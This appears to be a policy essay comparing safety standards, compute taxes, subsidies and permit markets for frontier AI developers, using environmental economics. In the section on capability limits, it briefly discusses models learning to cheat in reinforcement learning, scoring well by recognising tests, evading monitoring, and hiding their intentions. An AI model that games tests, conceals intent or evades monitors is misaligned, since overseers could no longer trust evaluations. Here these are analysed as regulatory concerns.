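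A strict minimum on the specialist alone can raise safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so a small extra cost would drive it out of business. Setting minimums for both companies achieves the same safety and leaves both better off than with no law. Without a law, each company bears the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the extra revenue, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part. Legal minimums make the extra work mandatory. In this example, minimums of 0.5 and 1 give the two companies their highest possible combined profit.

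In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies can also invest in performance. In an example with one developer and three specialists, a safety minimum of 1.2 for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three products. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer removes this effect and raises safety above the unregulated level without reducing performance. Performance can even rise if safety work makes performance easier to improve, as when cleaner training data helps both. But a safety minimum can reduce performance if safety and performance compete for the same resources.

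Like Tsoy's model, this one assumes that customers pay for safety, so it doesn't cover harm to strangers. It also has no motivated companies. A developer that cared about patients would be less willing to leave all the safety work to the specialist.

SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer, which should make backfiring less likely. But disclosure laws set no minimum for safety work, and a developer that trains efficiently may fall below the compute threshold. If a health regulator then sets a weak standard for medical chatbots, the specialist may be the only company that has to meet a minimum.

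### What should a capability limit measure?

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits on their models' capabilities and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

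Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. Perplexity also has an advantage over compute as a trigger, because it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better guide than compute, but doubts that it is exactly the right one.

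Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss after pretraining does not account for reinforcement learning. He compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
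| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers would probably do better than the historical rate, because a limit would give them a new reason to work on everything except pretraining.

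Kaplan worries that developers might instead train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where models often learn to cheat. Anthropic's own tests give this concern some support. Its automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. But Kaplan acknowledges that the larger models may score better only because they are better at recognising a test.

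He also expects developers to game the measure. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse at prediction, so it might leave some material out of pretraining and teach it later. Each company currently calculates loss on its own data and in its own units, so a regulator couldn't apply the same limit to all of them without first requiring a common test.

Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would check the results. This would be harder to game than one number, but an agency would have to decide what to do when the measures disagreed. OpenAI's proposal has a more basic gap. It doesn't specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that passed a limit without the safeguards, and until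 it does, the limits would bind only developers willing to accept them.

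## Does evidence about environmentally minded consumers carry over to AI developers?

Jacobsen and colleagues built their model of mixed motivation to describe households choosing lawns, refrigerators and light bulbs, and most experiments on prices and motivation involve shoppers, drivers or parents. AI developers are far fewer, compete with one another and make decisions as organisations, so only some of these lessons apply to them.

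### Why the number of parties matters

One household's refrigerator has almost no effect on the climate. Jacobsen and colleagues imagine a world of 7 billion people in which preventing a ton of carbon emissions is worth $40 to everyone together, so the average person's share is about six billionths of a dollar. Somebody who cares 100 times as much still values the ton at less than a millionth of a dollar. Neither would pay a cent more for an efficient refrigerator for that benefit, so a *V* of 100 makes no practical difference. Differences in electricity prices or personal taste matter far more, and in that case Jacobsen and colleagues expect a price to be the better policy.

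Some people do pay more for efficient refrigerators, perhaps for the warm glow. Another possible reason is what economists call an efficiency preference, an idea from Charness and Rabin (2002). A person with this preference adds a fraction *e* of everyone else's gain to their own. If everyone gains equally, then in a population of *N* people

*V = 1 + e(N − 1)*

As the population grows, each person's share of the benefit shrinks, but *V* rises to compensate. With an *e* of 1, a green buyer values the ton at the full $40. Even an *e* of 0.01 makes it worth 40 cents, 70 million times its value to a selfish buyer. The case for a minimum standard on refrigerators therefore depends on whether green buyers have this preference. Jacobsen and colleagues say there is little evidence either way, and that their results apply most generally to small groups.

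There are few leading AI developers, so their efforts can differ without such a preference. In the hospital example, the developer would bear $4 million, or 8%, of the $50 million of damage. A *V* of 2.5 is enough to make it run the tests, whereas a *V* of 100 hardly affects a consumer's choice of refrigerator.

But there are few developers, while the people at risk may number in the millions. In the model, the two groups are the same. If only five developers benefited from safety, and all benefited equally, a developer that counted everyone's gains in full would have a *V* of 5. In the hospital example, where most of the victims are outsiders, a developer with the same concern has a *V* of 12.5. Motivation could therefore differ more among five AI developers than among five neighbours whose untidy lawns affect only one another.

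Averages are also less useful when there are few companies. An experiment with hundreds of shoppers can show how shoppers respond on average, which is nearly enough to design a policy for millions of them. But the effect of a policy on nine companies depends on how those particular companies respond. If one of them stops caring, *q* falls by 11 percentage points.

The light bulb example carries over better, because it depends on costs, not numbers. Halogen bulbs give much the same light as older bulbs, so switching costs most households about the same, and a minimum standard works well. California introduced one between 2011 and 2013. People disagree more about the next step, to compact fluorescent bulbs, because some dislike the flicker or the colour. Jacobsen and colleagues favour a price for that step. Similarly, a minimum standard could cover basic safety work that costs every developer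 about the same, and a price could encourage more advanced work.

### Can a price weaken motivation?

The models in earlier sections assume that a policy doesn't change how much people care. An experiment in Israeli day-care centres suggests that it can. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that significantly more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, and that lateness didn't fall when the centres removed it. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa (Fines and Fees Justice Center, *A Fine Is A Price*). Six introduced the fine and four served as controls. In their 1998 draft, Gneezy and Rustichini describe four weeks of observation followed by 12 weeks with the fine.

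*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) summarises the usual explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Economists call this loss of motivation crowding out.

Perino, Panzone and Swanson, in *Motivation crowding in real consumption decisions*, looked for crowding out among 570 shoppers at Sainsbury's supermarkets in London in 2010. At a computer near the entrance, shoppers chose cola, milk, meat or spreads, then saw one of three changes and could choose again. They received a £5 voucher if they bought what they had chosen, and 96% did. The table shows how often people who had first chosen a high-carbon product switched to a cleaner one.

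| Change | Shoppers | Switched to a cleaner product |
|---|---|---|
| Label showing each product's carbon footprint | 85 | 23.7% |
| Lower price for clean products, explained by market conditions | 248 | 21.5% |
| The same lower price, described as a government subsidy for low-carbon products | 237 | 13.2% |

The subsidy gave shoppers both a lower price and a reason to care, yet it worked less well than either alone. For products other than milk, shoppers under the subsidy switched 18.4% of high-carbon choices to clean ones, but they also switched 19.8% of clean choices to high-carbon ones, so it had no detectable effect overall. Perino and colleagues think shoppers resented government interference in a private decision. The subsidies were small, 5p on a bottle of cola, and a larger one might have outweighed any resentment.

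Other results are mixed. Lanz and co-authors (2018) also found a weaker response to a visible carbon price than to an ordinary price change, but Woerner and colleagues (2023) found no sign of this effect. In *Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing*, Eßer surveyed 2,600 people in Germany in 2024 about their demand for fuel and found that drawing attention to the carbon price strengthened motivation on average. *Low taxes and informative nudges in the control of negative externalities* reports an experiment in which a tax displaced some moral motivation but still reduced harm more than an informative message did, even though the tax was half the ideal rate.

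The most relevant experiment is a classroom study by Goeschl and Perino (2012), in which participants could keep money or spend it on real European emission allowances. A tax weakened their motivation to reduce emissions, but an emission standard did not.

How much damage crowding out could do depends on the policy. In the running example, 40% of developers are motivated and do 3 units of safety effort, while the others do 1. The next table compares what happens if a policy leaves motivation intact with what happens if it makes motivated developers behave like the rest.

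| Policy | Average effort if motivation survives | Average effort if motivation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tax that leaves everything else unchanged | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Charge of $0.5 million for each unit below 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Subsidy of $1.2 million a unit | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Charge of $2 million for each unit below 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard of 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Without any policy, average safety effort is 1.8 units. A charge on shortfalls can lower it only if the charge is below $0.8 million a unit. The smaller the charge, the smaller the loss of motivation needed to lower the average. The day-care fine may likewise have been too small to make up for the guilt it removed. Losing motivation would reduce effort most under a compute tax, because the tax gives developers no other reason to make a safety effort.

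These figures show the worst case, and none of the experiments tested a company. AI developers already pay taxes and follow many regulations, so they are less likely than shoppers to resent interference in a private choice. But a manager could easily see a compute tax as payment for the risk that a model creates, as the parents apparently saw the fine. A government could reduce this danger by making clear that paying the tax doesn't relieve a developer of its other duties.

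### Does one developer's restraint lower the total?

Herweg and Schmidt (2022), in *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-conscious Consumers*, study another way policy can affect motivation. They assume that people limit their own emissions only if doing so reduces total emissions, and that politics keeps the price of emissions below the ideal level. They compare a carbon tax with a cap on total emissions, under which polluters must buy tradable permits.

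A motivated developer would use less compute under a tax than under a cap that raises the price by the same amount. Suppose a unit of compute costs $5 million and the government adds $3 million, either as a tax or through the price of a permit under a cap. The developer also counts each unit's harm as a cost of $2 million. Under the tax, it stops when another unit would earn it less than $10 million. Under the cap, it continues until another unit would earn it less than $8 million, because it knows someone else will use any permit it gives up.

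Herweg and Schmidt call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. When a careful buyer needs fewer permits, the permit price falls until somebody else buys the spare ones. A tax rate doesn't fall when a buyer cuts back, so the buyer's restraint lowers total emissions. Participants in a laboratory experiment by Ockenfels, Werner and Edenhofer (2019), which Herweg and Schmidt cite, also cut emissions more under a tax than under a cap.

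People who follow a moral rule whatever the consequences would still choose to pollute less under a cap. But this lowers the price of permits, which mainly helps people who care less.

A developer could also buy permits and leave them unused. In Herweg and Schmidt's model, people do this if their concern about a unit's harm exceeds the permit price. A developer whose concern was $4 million a unit would use compute until another unit earned less than $7 million, compared with $12 million under a tax. Perversely, it would use more compute with permits because it could offset each extra unit by buying another permit for $3 million, which it values at $4 million. The government must then issue more permits to keep their price from rising above the political limit, so unused permits don't reduce total emissions.

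If the government could set any price it liked, a tax and a cap could both achieve the ideal result. If there is a limit on how high the price can go, uncertain demand makes the two differ. A government that fixes the number of permits in advance must issue enough to keep the price within that limit when demand is highest, so the price is lower at other times, while a tax can stay at the limit throughout.

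A cap on compute could have a worse waterbed effect than a cap on carbon. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but a unit of compute may do $1 million of harm at a careful developer and $3 million at a careless one. If the careful developer gives up a unit under a tax, harm falls by $1 million, but if it gives up a permit under a cap and the careless developer buys it, harm rises by $2 million. In a small industry, a developer could also buy permits to deprive its rivals of compute and claim to be acting out of concern for safety.

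A compute tax wouldn't always avoid the waterbed effect. If chipmakers can sell every chip they make, a chip that one developer declines goes to another, with or without permits. A developer's restraint then lowers total compute only if chipmakers respond by making fewer chips.

Safety work isn't subject to the waterbed effect in the same way. A developer that runs extra tests lowers the risk from its own models under either policy, and its work above a minimum standard counts in full. That would change if the law instead required an industry-wide average of 2.4 units of safety effort and let developers trade credits. If the motivated 40% then raised their effort from 3 units to 4, the others could cut theirs from 2 to about 1.3.

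### What being careful costs a developer

The models of green households leave out competitive pressure. Shoppers can pay a little more for cleaner products for years without facing any, but a developer that spends more on safety than its rivals may have to charge more or invest less, and could lose customers, staff and investors.

Competition is another reason to prefer a standard. The table uses the running example and subtracts any subsidy from what developers spend on safety. It assumes customers pay nothing extra for safer models.

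| Policy | Motivated developer's cost ($ million) | Unmotivated developer's cost ($ million) | Difference ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Subsidy of $1.2 million a unit | 3.78 | −0.22 | 4.00 |
| Standard of 2 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Standard of 3 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |

The subsidy doesn't reduce the motivated developer's disadvantage. This developer receives $2.4 million more than its rival, but its safety work costs $6.4 million more. A compute tax doesn't reduce it either if both developers use the same amount of compute. A standard of 3 removes the disadvantage by making the rival do as much safety work.

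The effect could build up over time. Two equally large developers might each earn 20% a year on their capital before safety costs and reinvest all their profits. If safety costs the careful one 4.5% of its capital each year and the careless one 0.5%, the careful developer's share of their combined capital falls from 50% to about 42% in ten years. Average safety effort also falls, although neither developer has changed its behaviour.

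Leading developers show little sign of this so far, since the three with the highest safety grades also make the strongest public models. Caution could become a greater burden if their lead narrowed or investors became less generous.

### Who in a company has to care?

A household's motives are usually those of one or two people, but a company's depend on its founders, managers, staff and shareholders. Herweg and Schmidt point out that customers, employees and shareholders press firms to cut emissions. An AI developer faces similar pressures, and the balance between them can change.

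In the hospital example, a developer runs the tests if it gives other people's losses a weight of at least 0.13. Suppose its founders give those losses a weight of 0.5, its other shareholders give them none, and the company acts on the average of these weights, weighted by votes. If the founders have 40% of the votes, the company's weight is 0.2 and it runs the tests. If they sell shares and keep only 20% of the votes, the company's weight falls to 0.1 and it stops running the tests, even though the founders and the other shareholders care as much as they did before.

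A policy that relies on a developer's motives can therefore fail after a share sale or a change of chief executive. Under the $1.2 million subsidy, a developer that lost its motivation would cut its effort from 4.2 units to 2.2. Under an enforced standard of 3 units, it would keep doing 3 units.

Crowding out is also harder to predict in companies. The parents in Haifa paid the fine themselves, but a developer's finance department would pay a compute tax, and the researchers might hardly notice. The researchers could stay motivated even if managers came to treat the tax as payment for the risk. A subsidy that turned safety work into a way of earning money might reduce their motivation more, but nobody appears to have tested this at an AI company.

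### When customers pay for safety

Customers can reduce a careful developer's disadvantage by paying more for safer AI. In Tsoy's model of this market, firms that use a provider's AI can pay the provider for safety work, which helps all of them, or do some of their own, which helps only the firm that does it.

Each firm has a target for the total safety work behind its product, and adds whatever the provider leaves undone. If doubling the safety work halves the cost of accidents, the target is

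*target = √(A × b / λ)*

where *b* measures how costly accidents are, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and λ is the firm's cost for one unit of safety work. The formula makes it possible to compare fines, subsidies and audits.

A fine for accidents raises *b*, and a subsidy lowers λ. As long as the firms do some of the work, the target doubles under either a fine that makes accidents four times as costly or a subsidy that pays three quarters of the firms' safety costs. The fine reduces the firms' profits and may discourage them from using AI, while the subsidy requires public money. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of that money by taxing the companies involved.

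A subsidy for the provider may not raise safety. Suppose each firm's target is 10 units and the provider supplies 4, so the firm adds 6. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 7, the firm adds only 3 and the total is still 10. An audit that requires the provider to supply 7 units has the same result. The audit can still save money, because the provider does work once that each firm would otherwise repeat. It makes the product safer only if it requires more than 10 units.

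In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum for the finished product also has to exceed the firms' target to have any effect. A weaker minimum does no harm there, whereas in the model by Laufer and colleagues it can lead the developer to leave all the safety work to its customer. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler cost formula in the Laufer model, which also leaves out bargaining and competition between firms. A minimum that is too strict can still make firms give up the AI model.

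Who is legally responsible for accidents matters less. If a government moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and everyone does as much safety work as before. Adding new liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages it by making the product less profitable, which leaves less to gain from improving it.

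Tsoy doesn't consider a compute tax, but the formula suggests how one would affect the firms' safety work. If the tax applied to safety training and doubled its cost, the firms' target would fall by 29%.

Customer demand makes the provider's motives matter less for everyday errors, but not for harm to outsiders, such as when a criminal uses the same AI model to attack a hospital. A fine could give the provider's customers a reason to care about such an attack only if a court could connect the attack to their own use of the model. If the criminal got access directly from the developer, no customer would be willing to pay for the missing safeguards.

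## Where does the comparison with pollution control break down?

Harm from pollution usually depends on the total amount emitted, and a government that sets the wrong tax or cap can correct it later. AI may differ on both points.

### A carbon market for compute

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) makes the best case for the comparison. The proposal borrows from the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits to developers. Random audits and rising penalties would make evasion cost more than compliance. Christoph argues that compute suits such a market because cloud companies already meter and bill it.

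The permits would also be risk-weighted, so a developer that independent evaluators found less careful would need more permits for the same compute. For example, a careful developer might need one permit per unit of compute and a careless one three. If permits cost $1 million each, a careless developer with 20 units would save $40 million by becoming careful. A tax credit for verified safety work can offer the same reward, but with permits the size of the reward depends on the market price.

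If the weights match the harm, the scheme caps expected harm instead of compute. With 120 permits, careful developers could use 120 units of compute at $1 million of expected harm each, or careless developers could use 40 units at $3 million each. The total expected harm is $120 million either way.

The weakness is that the reward for safety rises and falls with the permit price. Christoph recalls that the European Union issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. If the price of a compute permit fell from $1 million to $100,000, the careless developer would save only $4 million by becoming careful, even though its models would be just as dangerous as before without a change in safety practices. The European Union later tightened its cap, and the emissions under it have fallen by about 47%, partly because of other climate policies.

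Some permit schemes would not reward safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual cap on the compute used to run models for consumers, but excludes training because capping it might harm research. The cap is meant to encourage efficiency, so a developer could do well under it with a model that used little compute and had no safeguards.

### Sulphur is a closer comparison than carbon

Carbon dioxide is unusual even among pollutants because it does the same harm whoever emits it. Tietenberg, in *Tradeable Permits when location matters*, explains that an efficient policy has to account for each source's location, local weather and chimney height. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits didn't account for these, and let power stations trade ton for ton, although a ton emitted near a city harms more people than one emitted in the desert.

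Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher, or just under 2%, with permit trading than if every plant had kept to its own permits. Plants in the sparsely populated West tended to sell permits to plants in the Midwest and East. Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn (2011), in *The social cost of trading*, make a similar comparison for 2000 to 2007 and put the extra damage at $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year.

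The two studies disagree about whether a uniform standard would have done better. Henry and colleagues find that trading caused $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion a year more damage than a uniform standard. Chan and colleagues find that it caused $170 million less damage and saved the plants about $200 million. But the hypothetical standard they compare it with covers only 761 older coal-fired units and lets them emit as much in total as they did with trading. Those units had bought many of their permits from other plants, so the comparison leaves out much of the harm from moving emissions east.

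Trading did harm because pollution tended to do the most damage in the places where cutting it was expensive. Compute permits could have the same problem. Suppose another unit of compute would earn either of two developers $10 million before safety costs. The careful developer spends $3 million per unit on safety and counts the $1 million of harm that remains as its own loss, so it will pay up to $6 million for a permit. The careless one spends nothing on safety and ignores the harm, so it will pay up to $10 million. If every unit of compute needs a permit, the careless developer outbids the careful one, and the harm from that unit is $3 million instead of $1 million.

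Christoph's weights can reverse this. If the careless developer needs three permits per unit, it can pay only $3.3 million per permit, and the careful developer outbids it. Any weight above 1.67 is enough. But if the careless developer learns to pass the evaluation without becoming safer, its weight falls to 1 and it wins the auction again.

The order in which developers train their models may matter too. Sammet and Wale propose a tax based on a model's size and its training data. In their example, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3 would be $1 billion, about 200 times its training cost. A reader commenting on the proposal objects that 1,000 motorists do 1,000 times the harm of one, whereas the first developer to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than those that follow. Suppose the first model adds $100 million of expected harm and four later models of the same size add $10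 million each. A flat tax equal to the average harm would be $28 million per model, which is $72 million too little for the first and $18 million too much for each of the others.

The commenter would charge developers only for models near or beyond the state of the art. That makes sense if the danger comes from being first. But a later developer with weak safeguards may do more harm than a careful pioneer, and it would not pay a levy charged only to the pioneer.

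### When the least careful developer decides the risk

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, points out that the level of a public good doesn't always depend on the sum of people's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, and under a best-shot rule, only the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city's defences. Their strength may depend on the total work put into a wall, the height of the wall's lowest point, or the height of the tallest of several walls.

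Each rule fits some harms from AI. Everyday errors add up across models. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can try different models until one helps, so the risk depends on the least guarded model. A safety method that everyone can copy needs only one inventor. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, as an example.

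The running example has five developers, two of whom are motivated. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody makes any safety effort, and each unit of whichever effort counts halves that risk.

| Policy | Effort of each developer | Average effort | Risk if the average counts | Risk if the lowest counts | Risk if the highest counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 11.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
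| Subsidy of $1.2 million a unit | 4.2, 4.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.0% | 8.7% | 2.2% |
| Standard of 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The subsidy and the standard produce the same average effort, but the standard is much safer if safety depends on the developer making the least effort, and the subsidy is safer if it depends on the one making the most. If each developer adds its own independent risk, as in one version of the race model by Jensen and colleagues, the standard is still safer, but by a smaller margin. With a starting risk of 8% for each developer, the total risk is 4.9% under the standard and 6.0% under the subsidy.

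The subsidy would have to rise to $2 million a unit to cut the weakest-link risk to 5%. Motivated developers would then do 5 units and the others 3, at an average cost of $7.7 million, compared with $4.5 million under the standard. The saving from the standard would grow from $0.48 million to $3.2 million per developer.

This assumes that motivated developers keep doing more than the others. In Varian's model they don't, because effort above the lowest level changes nothing. Without a policy, motivated developers who believed this would drop from 3 units to 1, and neither their number nor the strength of their concern would affect the risk. A subsidy would no longer waste money on them, since they would only match the others, but its result would be hard to predict. At $2 million a unit, the developers could settle at any common level between 2 and 3 units, because none would gain by raising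 its effort alone, whereas a standard of 3 would require 3 units from all of them.

Varian reaches a similar conclusion about liability law. Under strict liability, a party that causes a failure pays for the damage whether or not it was careless. This doesn't work in general in the weakest-link case, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care, and its own carelessness is enough to cause the failure. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it took less than a set level of care. Both parties then do best by reaching that level, provided each expects the other to.

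A standard is useful even if no AI developer relies on another's effort, because developers are not identical and most of their potential victims are outsiders. The case for a standard would be weaker if neither were true. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less when the weakest link determines how much is supplied, because nobody can leave the job to others. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), players in laboratory experiments behaved as this theory predicts. Varian shows that identical parties even choose the ideal level of effort if they are the only ones at risk.

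If safety depends on the weakest link, a standard also has to cover every developer. In Varian's model, systems become less reliable as more parties join, because each newcomer may have higher costs than any existing party. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is reasonable if harm grows with a company's size, but it could leave out the developer that matters most if safety depends on the weakest link.

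### Steep harm or steep costs?

Weitzman (1974), in the original *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which instrument a government should choose if it is unsure what compliance will cost. Fixing the quantity leaves the cost uncertain, and fixing the price leaves the quantity uncertain. Applied to safety effort, the rule is

*advantage of a price = σ² × (k − D) / (2k²)*

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of one more unit. That cost rises by *k* with each unit, and the harm that one more unit prevents falls by *D*. The price is better than a fixed quantity if *k* is larger than *D*, and worse if *k* is smaller.

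Suppose the government wants 3 units of safety effort from a developer that responds only to payment. The government expects one more unit at that level to cost $3 million and prevent $3 million of harm, but the true cost is equally likely to be $1 million higher or $1 million lower. Under a standard, the developer provides 3 units in either case. If *k* is 1 and the government instead sets a price of $3 million per unit, the developer provides 2 units when costs are high and 4 when they are low.

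If *D* is 3, the price causes a $1 million loss whether costs are high or low. When costs are high, the developer skips a unit that would have cost $3.5 million and prevented $4.5 million of harm. When costs are low, it does an extra unit that costs $2.5 million and prevents only $1.5 million of harm.

| Fall in harm prevented (*D*) | Rise in cost (*k*) | Effort under the price | Advantage of the price ($ million) |
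|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 or 4 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 or 4 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 or 5 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.9 or 3.1 | 0.035 |

The price's losses in the table are much larger than its gains. Weitzman noticed this too, and thought cautious planners would often prefer quantities because quantities are better at avoiding very bad mistakes. In one of his examples, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would get the flights at the lowest cost, but too few planes might come.

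Costs and harm may also rise together. A model that hides its intentions is harder to make safe, and making it safe matters more. Weitzman shows that this favours setting a quantity, because under a price developers do less safety work when costs are high, which is when the work is most valuable. In the first row of the table, suppose each unit prevents $0.5 million more harm when costs are $1 million higher, and $0.5 million less when costs are $1 million lower. The price's advantage of $0.375 million then becomes a disadvantage of $0.125 million.

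The same calculation can include uncertainty about motives. This does more damage than uncertainty about costs, because a developer with low costs does extra work cheaply, whereas a motivated developer's extra work costs as much as anyone's. The loss from using a price is the variance of the developer's motivation times (*k* + *D*)/(2*k*²). If there is a 40% chance that the developer values a unit at $3 million and a 60% chance that it values it at $1 million, the variance is 0.96. In the first row, this adds a loss of $0.60 million from using a price, which is more than the price's whole advantage.

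Prices do better with many independent producers, because one producer's high costs offset another's low ones. For *n* producers, Weitzman's formula multiplies *D* by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between their costs. Here *k* refers to the industry as a whole. Suppose there are five developers, *D* is 3 and *k* is 1. If the developers' costs are uncorrelated, *D* becomes 0.6 and the price does better. If ρ is 0.5, *D* becomes 1.8 and the standard does better. AI developers use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. And if the risk depends on the developer that makes the least safety effort, one developer's extra effort can't make up for another's shortfall.

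This leaves open whether the harm from AI is steep. It would be if one more unit of safety made the difference between control and catastrophe, but nobody knows where that point lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 units, each unit up to 10 prevents a tenth of the expected harm, so *D* is zero and Weitzman's rule favours a price. It favours a fixed quantity only if the government has some idea of where that point lies.

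### Which quantity should a government fix?

Even if it is best to fix a quantity, that quantity need not be compute. A cap on compute makes total compute certain but leaves the harm uncertain, because harm also depends on which developers hold the permits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against using a compute threshold to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests several other quantities.

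| What the government would fix | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that serves outside customers | At least 70% | How safe the models are |
| Share of compute for published safety research | At least 25% | Whether the research works |
| Age of the models that help with AI research | At least nine months | How much safety work developers do in that time |
| Risk of an existential catastrophe | At most 1% a month for each company | How developers keep within it |

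The minimum for safety research is the closest of these to a safety standard. The group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from ordinary research, so it would make developers publish their code and results, with some exceptions. A company that used the safety share to build stronger models would then pay the full cost and hand the results to its rivals. The group would begin at 5% of compute and raise the share if the research proved useful. But developers may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the research less relevant to their leading models.

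A limit on risk comes closest to what a government wants, and it rewards any method that works, such as using a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the suggested limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in 17 months. American aviation rules, which the group cites for comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

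The limit also depends on the judgement of outside assessors, whom companies would press for lower estimates. A hostile government could use the limit to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule that applies the same compute share to everyone. Weitzman points out that a pass-or-fail rule has an advantage over a price in cases like an open-pit mine, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out but easy to check whether the required equipment is installed. Auditors could similarly check how a company divides its compute long before they could agree on the risk.

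### Who would move abroad?

Carbon taxes can drive factories to countries without such taxes, and AI training may be easier to move than a factory. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal notes that a developer could rent servers in a more permissive country. Blomquist and colleagues call such moves regulatory flight and see them as a reason for broad agreement on standards.

A tax could drive more developers abroad than a standard with the same effect on safety, because the tax falls on all of a developer's compute, while the standard adds only the cost of the extra safety work. Suppose an unmotivated developer spends $200 million on training compute and could move the work abroad for $30 million. A 25% tax would cost it $50 million, so it would leave. The standard of 3 units would cost it only $4 million more than it spends now, so it would stay.

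A compute tax also gives careful and careless developers the same reason to move abroad, whereas a standard drives out only the careless ones, because it adds no costs for the careful. If the least careful developer determines the overall risk, such a standard may achieve little, because a catastrophe abroad could do as much harm at home as a domestic one.

A government can prevent some of this by applying its rules where developers sell their models instead of where they train them. It could test an imported model itself, but it would have to rely on foreign records to know how much compute was used to train the model. A standard is therefore easier to apply at the border than a compute tax. Neither would cover a model that its developer used only inside the company.

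Slowing AI development at home can also slow rivals abroad, whereas domestic carbon cuts rarely reduce emissions elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects limits on American companies to slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to imitate and weaker algorithms to steal. The project would relax the American limit on risk if China sped up anyway.

Governments acting separately may also choose the wrong instrument. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that each government does best to apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits, if uncertainties in different places are unrelated. Suppose *D* is 3 for the world and *k* is 1, so a fixed quantity is better for the world. A country that bears a quarter of the harm counts a *D* of only 0.75, which is less than *k*, so it chooses a price.

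### Mistakes that nobody can correct

The European carbon market survived its early mistakes because issuing too many permits led to a few years of extra emissions, and regulators could then tighten the cap. Weitzman's rule for choosing between a tax and a quantity limit matters only because such corrections take time. If governments and firms could adjust at once, the initial choice would make no difference.

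The AI Futures Project argues that judging a policy by its results doesn't work when a single failure is unacceptable and irreversible. After ten years without a catastrophe, a regulator could also easily mistake a risky policy for a much safer one. A policy with a 5% annual risk of catastrophe would have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a policy with a 0.5% annual risk would have a 95% chance.

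This is a problem for both instruments, but it is worse for a price because the government also has to predict how developers will respond to it. A government pricing pollution could learn how polluters respond by trying different prices, but with AI it might have no chance to raise a price that proved too low.

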